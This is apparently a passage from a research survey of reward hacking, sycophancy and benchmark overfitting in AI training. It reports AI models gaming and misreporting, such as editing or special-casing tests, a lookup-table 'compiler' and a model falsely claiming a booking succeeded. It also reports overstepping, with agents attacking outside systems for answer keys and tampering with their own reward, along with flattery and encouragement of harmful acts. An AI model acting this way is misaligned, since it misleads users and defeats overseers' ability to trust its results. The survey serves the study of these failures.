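An exploited reward can also affect later models. Rogero retells OpenAI's account of a reward model the company built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, which did the same. This loop of reward and repetition did not require any model to understand its grader.

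### Telling a model not to cheat

If a model can recognise that an exploit goes against the user's wishes, the simplest remedy would be to tell it not to use exploits. METR tried this on a task where o3 often cheated. It added different sentences to the instructions, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
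|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that none of the requests came close to solving the problem on this task. But with 20 runs, a measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 56 and 94 per cent, so the table doesn't show that asking for intended methods made things worse, or that the last two requests helped. METR also acknowledges that o3 may have recognised the Alzheimer's story as contrived.

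Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the effect of instructions on many more tasks. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one, so a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told the models to give the written instructions priority. No correct program can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge whether a solution was honest.

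A language model wrote the contradictory tests, and the researchers discarded any that passed with the original correct repair or with the code left unrepaired. This left 349 tasks based on real software projects, each in both versions. They also made 103 pairs of smaller programming puzzles but could not check these the same way because no standard solutions were available. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

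GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off software tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, returned a different answer on each call, or made comparisons always come out true. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

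Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not reported |
| Stricter instructions, software tasks | 66% → 54% | not reported | 55% → 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, software tasks | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

Different instructions may explain why the puzzle result looks inconsistent with METR's. METR added only prohibitions, whereas the strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* told the model to stop and explain the fault if it found a faulty test, which gave it another way to finish. The third row of the table supports this reading, because giving the model a formal way to hand the task back had a much larger effect on the software tasks than stricter wording did. The loosest puzzle instructions also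 told models to "pass all tests", so part of the 92 per cent reflects a model following one of two incompatible instructions.

Much of what helps an agent pass tests honestly also seems to help it cheat. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that recognised them. Across all the models, letting them use feedback to resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

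### Passing every test without a working program

An agent can also fail the user without touching the tests or looking up an answer. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each came with a full written description and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. A second, hidden set tests the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate the "reward hacking gap".

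Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but hidden pass rates varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. Gaps were larger on longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

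In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of about 2,900 lines, and submitted a "compiler" that only looked them up. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler and kept the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

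Such blatant exploits were rare. More often the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests in this case, so "reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for much of what they measure. Under the definition used here, a program that falls short because the agent could not do better is an ordinary failure that the visible tests missed, though users who rely on those tests are misled in either case.

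Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. For the database, it reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, apparently because the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to before the tests were added. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. Letting the agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

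### Whether more capable models cheat more

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for more capable models. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites a 2026 analysis by Cursor, which makes a code editor, that found that more capable models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

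These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the causes of an exploit. A model is more likely to cheat if it can't complete the task honestly, if it can find a flaw in the grader, and if its training has made it willing to use one. A more capable model has less need to cheat but is better able to find flaws. Its willingness depends on how the developer trained it, which may change between releases.

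Each benchmark measures a different mixture of a model's ability and its tendency to exploit tests. In *SpecBench*, nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model failed. Finding that weaker models have larger gaps is therefore close to finding that they write worse programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, no model can pass the tests honestly, so greater capability only makes a model better able to exploit them. The improvement among Claude models suggests that training can outweigh this ability, at least on the kinds of tests the developer had in mind.

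Task difficulty matters for the same reason. Rogero cites evidence that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse with their impossible tasks, where models cheated more if the original task was easier. Even to cheat on a task in a large software project, an agent has to understand the project. Since the impossible tasks had no honest solution, an easier original only made cheating easier.

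A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will cheat less because it is better at programming. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Rogero's survey finds clearer agreement about exploits becoming more sophisticated than about their becoming more frequent. More sophisticated exploits are harder to notice, so if exploits are becoming more sophisticated, measured rates may increasingly understate the true ones.

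### What rewarded cheating teaches beyond the task

A model that learns to fool a test program may also learn to misbehave more broadly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case. They gave a model knowledge of some exploits, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, and it learned to use the exploits. In tests that had nothing to do with passing a grader, it also deceived people, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment". Rogero notes that further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks.

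One explanation is that the training changes the character the model plays. The model has read a lot of text in which cheats are also liars, so rewarding it for cheating may strengthen the whole character. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute describe the model's inference as going from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". They repeated the experiment on four openly available models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, using programming contest problems with three deliberate flaws in the grader.

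The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but they misbehaved in other ways much less consistently. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of responses on average. Most of that came from one test about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65 per cent. On three other tests, the rate was between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. In one setting, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

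Golechha and colleagues also found that in two of the four models, the invented documents raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect in theirs. Part of the misconduct in the replication may therefore come from the documents about cheating rather than from rewards for it. The documents can't explain all of it, since some misconduct also appeared when the researchers described the exploits only in the instructions.

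Researchers on the MATS fellowship, an AI safety training programme, left out both the documents and the hints. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders and let them discover the exploits on their own. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to. They also cheated more in some new environments, mostly ones that resembled the training. On the misconduct tests from the Anthropic study, however, both scored near zero, except on one test where Kimi did no worse after training than before. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught the models a collection of tricks without any general aim or character.

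In 2026, Anthropic ran a much larger experiment and got a different result. It trained a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 production environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems without authorisation to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave dangerous biological advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared to behave normally when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not have scored well. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, which distinguishes this result from the broad bad character in the 2025 study.

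In both the fellowship's work and the 2026 Anthropic experiments, misconduct depended on whether there was a score to gain. The fellowship team's models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop, whereas Anthropic's model pursued the score through long sequences of harmful actions. Model size and the amount of training may explain the difference, but nobody has varied these while holding everything else fixed.

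In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic thinks it plausible that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents of this kind, though a simulation in which a cheating model acts similarly cannot show what caused a real incident.

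If misconduct appears mainly where a score is at stake, safety tests without an obvious grader will miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal the misalignment behind its models' security incidents. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, where success is evidence of misconduct, as in *ImpossibleBench*.

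### Whether a model follows its grader or its user

An ordinary test cannot show whether a model is trying to help the user or to satisfy the grader, because a good grader rewards helping the user. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it for some other purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

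In work that Rogero summarises, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether o3 follows what users and developers want or what the grading algorithm rewards. They further trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about both, then observed which one its behaviour followed when the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and this tendency increased over the course of its reinforcement learning.

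This is more direct evidence than a model cheating on a flawed test, which could come from a memorised trick, because here the model had to use new information about what the grader would reward. It also fits poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning teaches only a collection of tricks, although o3 and the models in the fellowship study had very different training. The evidence still comes from behaviour after researchers had implanted beliefs, and the conflict may have been much plainer than in ordinary use, where a model has to guess how its work will be graded.

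### Giving a model permission to cheat

Since developers can't find every flaw in their graders, some have tried to change what a model learns from cheating. In a method called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, then remove this permission when people use the model.

The effect of rewarding an exploit depends on what the instructions allowed. If they forbid exploits and the model uses one anyway, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as the exploit. If they permit exploits, the model can use one while still doing as the developer asked. Training is then less likely to push the model towards a dishonest character, and the model should still follow a later instruction to solve tasks properly. The model also has no reason to hide a permitted exploit, so developers can see which graders are exploitable.

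MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced the spread of misconduct, and they recommend it as one defence among several. The method isn't meant to stop the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different instructions, and it learned to exploit the grader under all of them, soonest when the instructions asked it to. The model still learns little about programming from a task when it exploits the grader.

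In that experiment, models trained with permission to cheat had the highest rates of misconduct on two of the tests, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Golechha and colleagues describe the results as unclear. The experiment is only weak evidence against the method because they used one small model and a KL penalty, which their later runs suggested may reduce misconduct.

More troublingly, inoculation might hide misconduct without preventing it. Rogero cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment hidden behind "contextual triggers". A model might then behave well in ordinary tests but badly when something in its instructions resembles its training. A developer who tested it only without the permission would think the method had worked.

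The fellowship researchers tried the reverse. Partway through training, they told their models in the strongest terms that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable, but kept rewarding it. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the warning. Scores on the misconduct tests hardly changed, although misconduct should have spread if disobedience were enough to produce a bad character. The models may have learned to ignore the instruction. If so, forbidding or permitting exploits would have little effect on what the models learned from using them.

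## What happens when human approval is the training signal

When developers train a model on people's ratings, the model can earn a higher score by giving better answers or by giving answers that people approve of for some other reason, and training reinforces both in the same way. People can notice problems that software tests don't cover, but unlike tests, they can also be persuaded that an answer is better than it is.

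### Three things a rating may track

Suppose the programmer with the crashing program gives a proposed fix a thumbs-up. The rating may reflect liking (the answer pleases the programmer at that moment), endorsement (the programmer would still approve after running the fix on difficult inputs and reading the code), or benefit (the program now works and the programmer is better off). Endorsement doesn't guarantee benefit, since the programmer could study the code for an afternoon and still miss a security hole. With personal advice, the user has nothing to run and may never find out whether the advice was good.

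Developers mainly want answers that benefit users, but a quick rating mostly measures whether the rater liked the answer. Ratings are useful because, for ordinary answers, the ones people like also tend to benefit them. The clearest exception is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when they are wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much participants liked a model and a possible harm from talking to it. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Half got a version that affirmed their actions, and the rest got one that did not. On seven-point scales, the affirmed participants rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.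 Even so, they rated the model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. In a companion experiment, Cheng and colleagues used written scenarios in which a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, about 2 points and 1.4 points, but participants only imagined themselves in the situation.

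The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models included GPT-5, and telling participants that an answer came from an AI did not weaken its effect. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit community had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

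### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Raters seem to have a mild bias towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and, in human comparison data, a preference for answers that match the user's views. The paper argues that changes in the raters' state can add another bias, which the reward model also learns.

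Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training affects a bias towards agreement. Reward models usually convert preferences into scores using log-odds, so if raters prefer one answer to another with probability p, the model learns a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). A 60 to 40 preference gives a difference of 0.41.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, raters prefer agreement 60 to 40, and the answers otherwise earn the same reward. With the KL penalty of λ per nat from Gans's example, the resulting score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/λ), or 1.5 to the power 1/λ.

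| KL penalty λ | Trained model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The raters chose agreement six times in ten, but the model trained with the weakest penalty agrees more than nine times in ten. This is because training moves probability towards whatever scores higher, even if the difference is small, rather than matching the raters' proportions. A model that rarely agreed with the false belief before training would end up agreeing less often. If it started at one time in a thousand, it would reach only about 5 per cent at λ = 0.1.

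Shapira and colleagues proved a more general result. As in Goldilocks' Law, the initial effect of weak optimisation depends on a covariance, in this case between agreement and reward across the original model's answers. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers, and falls if they have a lower one. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. The rare output C caused a similar reversal in Gans's example.

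The share of comparisons that agreement wins can be a misleading guide to whether optimisation will make agreement more common. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth because it is so bad, agreement wins 54 per cent of the comparisons. But its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement less common.

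To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with openly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

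The theory also suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60-to-40 example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all policies that agree no more often than the original model. They did not test the penalty, which requires a detector of agreement with false beliefs. The detector would itself be a proxy, and they warn that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

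They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when users rate the answers to their own requests, because they will tend to prefer answers that repeat their misconceptions. If so, a chatbot's thumbs-up button is a riskier source of rewards than paid raters judging other people's conversations.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Raters can like an answer they wouldn't endorse even when they hold no mistaken beliefs, because a hurried rater can miss an error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. They used two small and now old models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs.

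For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

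The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had 3 minutes per answer and programmers had 10. The correct labels came from people who worked without a time limit, so the study roughly compares what people approve of in a hurry with what they would endorse after taking the time to check.

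| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier.

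When arguing for wrong answers, the original model often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant text, while the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one option. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

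To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. The models then gave more correct answers and misled evaluators much less. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments made without a time limit, yet it did no better than the general one at preventing misleading answers, so giving raters more time may not be enough. Researchers have also tried helping raters with critiques or debates between models.

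The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reading results are firmer. They also mean that a developer who reads a few samples may not notice the problem, because the answers can mislead the developer too.

### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on users' own ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

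In one setting, the model tried to book a flight for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it began to do within a few rounds of training.

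Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result by Shapira and colleagues helps explain why making these users rare gave so little protection. Their formula applies to each request separately, so other users' ratings don't cancel the incentive, as long as the conversation shows which kind of user the model is talking to. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

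When 2 per cent of users gave such ratings, training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests contained none of the cues that set off its harmful answers. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of it, which is harder to detect.

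The researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and some were caricatures. The experiment gives no estimate of how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a real case of sycophancy in a product with 500 million weekly users. It described the episode in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

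The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several changes that are harmless individually could together make training encourage flattery. Suppose flattering answers at first score 0.5 below plain ones, and each of three changes raises their score by 0.2. After any one change, flattering answers still score 0.3 below plain ones, so training discourages them, but after all three they score 0.1 above, so training encourages them. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals.

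OpenAI ran its usual checks before launching the update. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and usage with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

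OpenAI decided to release the update despite the testers' doubts because the metrics were good. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

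The A/B test failed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a thumbs-up more likely, a test that counts thumbs-up will usually show an improvement, whatever else has changed. The offline evaluations were more independent of the reward but did not cover the behaviour that went wrong. The expert testers did notice a problem, but their judgement was too vague to outweigh the numbers. Feedback after the launch also revealed the problem, perhaps because people who enjoy one flattering answer can still object once they see that every answer flatters them. OpenAI has not said which signals convinced it.

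OpenAI then changed its process so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. The company also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some releases. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may bring the reward closer to endorsement, but users can be satisfied and keep returning even when the model has not helped them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to the model that affirmed them.

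There is little public evidence on how well these changes worked. GPT-5, which came out after the rollback, was among the 11 models in the *Science* study, but an average over 11 models cannot show whether OpenAI's models improved. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist asked a later version of ChatGPT a few leading questions. It usually pushed back, but it only partly agreed with the claim that social media had made people happier and answered "Broadly, yes" to the opposite claim. This evidence is anecdotal, and Reddit users disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters them.

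### How a bias passes from one model to the next

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said users would be able to choose from several default personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", was the source of the goblins in Rogero's survey. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced them.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI searched its answers for verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This didn't seem alarming until mentions of the creatures increased again in GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

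OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Training applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion when the instructions didn't ask for that personality.

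Reusing answers gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often train a new model to imitate good answers from an earlier one before starting reinforcement learning. When OpenAI searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

A simplified model shows how a small bias can grow when models are trained on earlier models' answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a goblin, and each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of a goblin. If every new model starts from the same clean data, each ends up with goblins in about 0.2 per cent of its answers. If every new model instead learns entirely from the previous model's answers, goblins appear in about 3 per cent of answers after five generations and in about half after ten. A KL penalty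 doesn't prevent this, because it measures each model's distance from a starting point that already has the bias.

In practice developers mix reused answers with fresh data. Let s be the reused share, k the factor by which each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the habit, and p₀ its frequency in fresh data. While the habit is still rare, its frequency after each generation is about

new frequency = k × (s × old frequency + (1 − s) × p₀).

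If ks is below 1, the frequency settles at k(1 − s)p₀/(1 − ks). With k = 2 and s = 0.3, the habit levels off at 3.5 times its frequency in fresh data. With s = 0.6, ks is 1.2 and the habit keeps growing until it is no longer rare. Removing the biased reward brings k back to about 1, while filtering the reused answers prevents the habit from spreading through them.

OpenAI did both, and also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention goblins and several other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction.

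OpenAI hasn't reported how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward's direct effect on other personalities. It also hasn't said whether the Nerdy reward was learned from human ratings, though any reward with a slight bias could start the same loop. Goblins were fairly easy to trace because a word search finds them. A slight tendency to agree with users could pass between models in the same way, but it would be much harder to search for or filter out.

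### What people notice that written rules miss

Developers keep using human judgement because the alternatives also fail. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarising system trained on ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. The system learned to write barely readable summaries, a problem any reader would have noticed at once.

Even a perfectly accurate reward for correctness leaves out some of what users want. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their reading model only for choosing the right option, it chose correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. It is hard to write a rule for what makes an explanation clear to a particular reader, but that reader can judge whether it is clear without being able to state the rule.

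Human preferences also discourage sycophancy more often than they encourage it, at least on factual questions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models gave higher scores to answers that corrected the user on most questions, and optimising for those scores made answers to these questions more truthful. Negative ratings may be especially useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate a complaint without making approval the training target.

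Replacing people with a model that applies written principles doesn't remove the difficulty. Williams and colleagues gave one of their filtering models a list of principles for identifying harmful answers, and that filter was not clearly better than the others they tried. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy. But the warning before the GPT-4o launch came from testers who had spent time talking to the model and could say only that it felt slightly off.

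## What happens when developers select on evaluation scores

A developer who trains twenty versions of a coding model and releases the one with the highest test score is applying best-of-n sampling to models, so on average that score will be higher than the model's true ability warrants.

Suppose each of the twenty models would correctly handle 60 per cent of the repair requests customers might send. The developer tests them all on 500 requests. By chance, each model's score will differ somewhat from 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above 60 per cent, which is about 64 per cent. The developer would report a four-point gain from choosing a model that is no better than the other nineteen. A test with 5,000 requests would reduce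 the exaggeration to 1.3 points.

If the models differ in true accuracy, selection also finds better ones. When their true accuracies also vary by 2.2 points, the winner scores 5.8 points above the average model, and half of that gap is real improvement. The harm in this simple case is mostly that the winner's score overstates how well it will perform, which the developer can correct by testing the winner once on fresh requests.

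### Sharing and reusing the questions

The calculation treated the models' luck as independent, as if each took a separate test. In practice all twenty answer the same questions, and similar models tend to fail the same ones. A test that happens to contain many easy questions raises every score and has no effect on which model wins. If two models' scores have correlation r across the tests the developer might have drawn, the average exaggeration shrinks to 4.1 × √(1 − r) points, or about 2 points for r = 0.75. The shared luck can still make all twenty scores too high or too low, and comparing the models won't reveal it. Rerunning the winner on the same questions doesn't help much either, because much of its luck comes from which questions the test contains.

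Using one test for months can do more damage than a single round of selection, because each score helps the developer decide what to try next. For example, suppose a contestant knows nothing about the subject of a test with 500 yes/no questions. The contestant submits random answer sheets and learns only the total score of each. The contestant then reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below half, so that every sheet agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance. For the final entry, the contestant answers each question by majority vote among the sheets, which combines their slight advantages.

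| Answer sheets scored | Score of the best single sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 56% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |

The final entry would still get only half the answers right on new questions. A thousand total scores are enough to produce an impressive result without any underlying knowledge, so one might reasonably expect heavily used benchmarks to become worthless.

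### Tests that withstood years of use

Two large studies of ordinary machine learning found much less damage than this argument suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for a set of test items. Kaggle randomly splits the items into public and private parts. Contestants see only their public score during the competition, but the private score decides the winner. A public score well above the private one is a sign that a contestant has adapted to the public items.

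In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point. These gaps were larger than chance would produce, so some adaptation may have occurred, but it made little practical difference. The clear exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public items, another took all its data from seven people, and in a third the split between public and private data was not properly random.

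Test size explains part of this. The competition with the most entries received 35,247, scored on a public set of almost 250,000 items. At that size the standard deviation of a score is at most 0.1 points, so even the luckiest of 35,247 equally good entries would score only about 0.4 points too high. With 90 items, the luckiest of twenty equally good entries could score about 10 points too high. But size isn't the whole explanation, since contestants could in principle have exploited their scores much more cleverly. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that making real progress in these competitions was easier than overfitting substantially.

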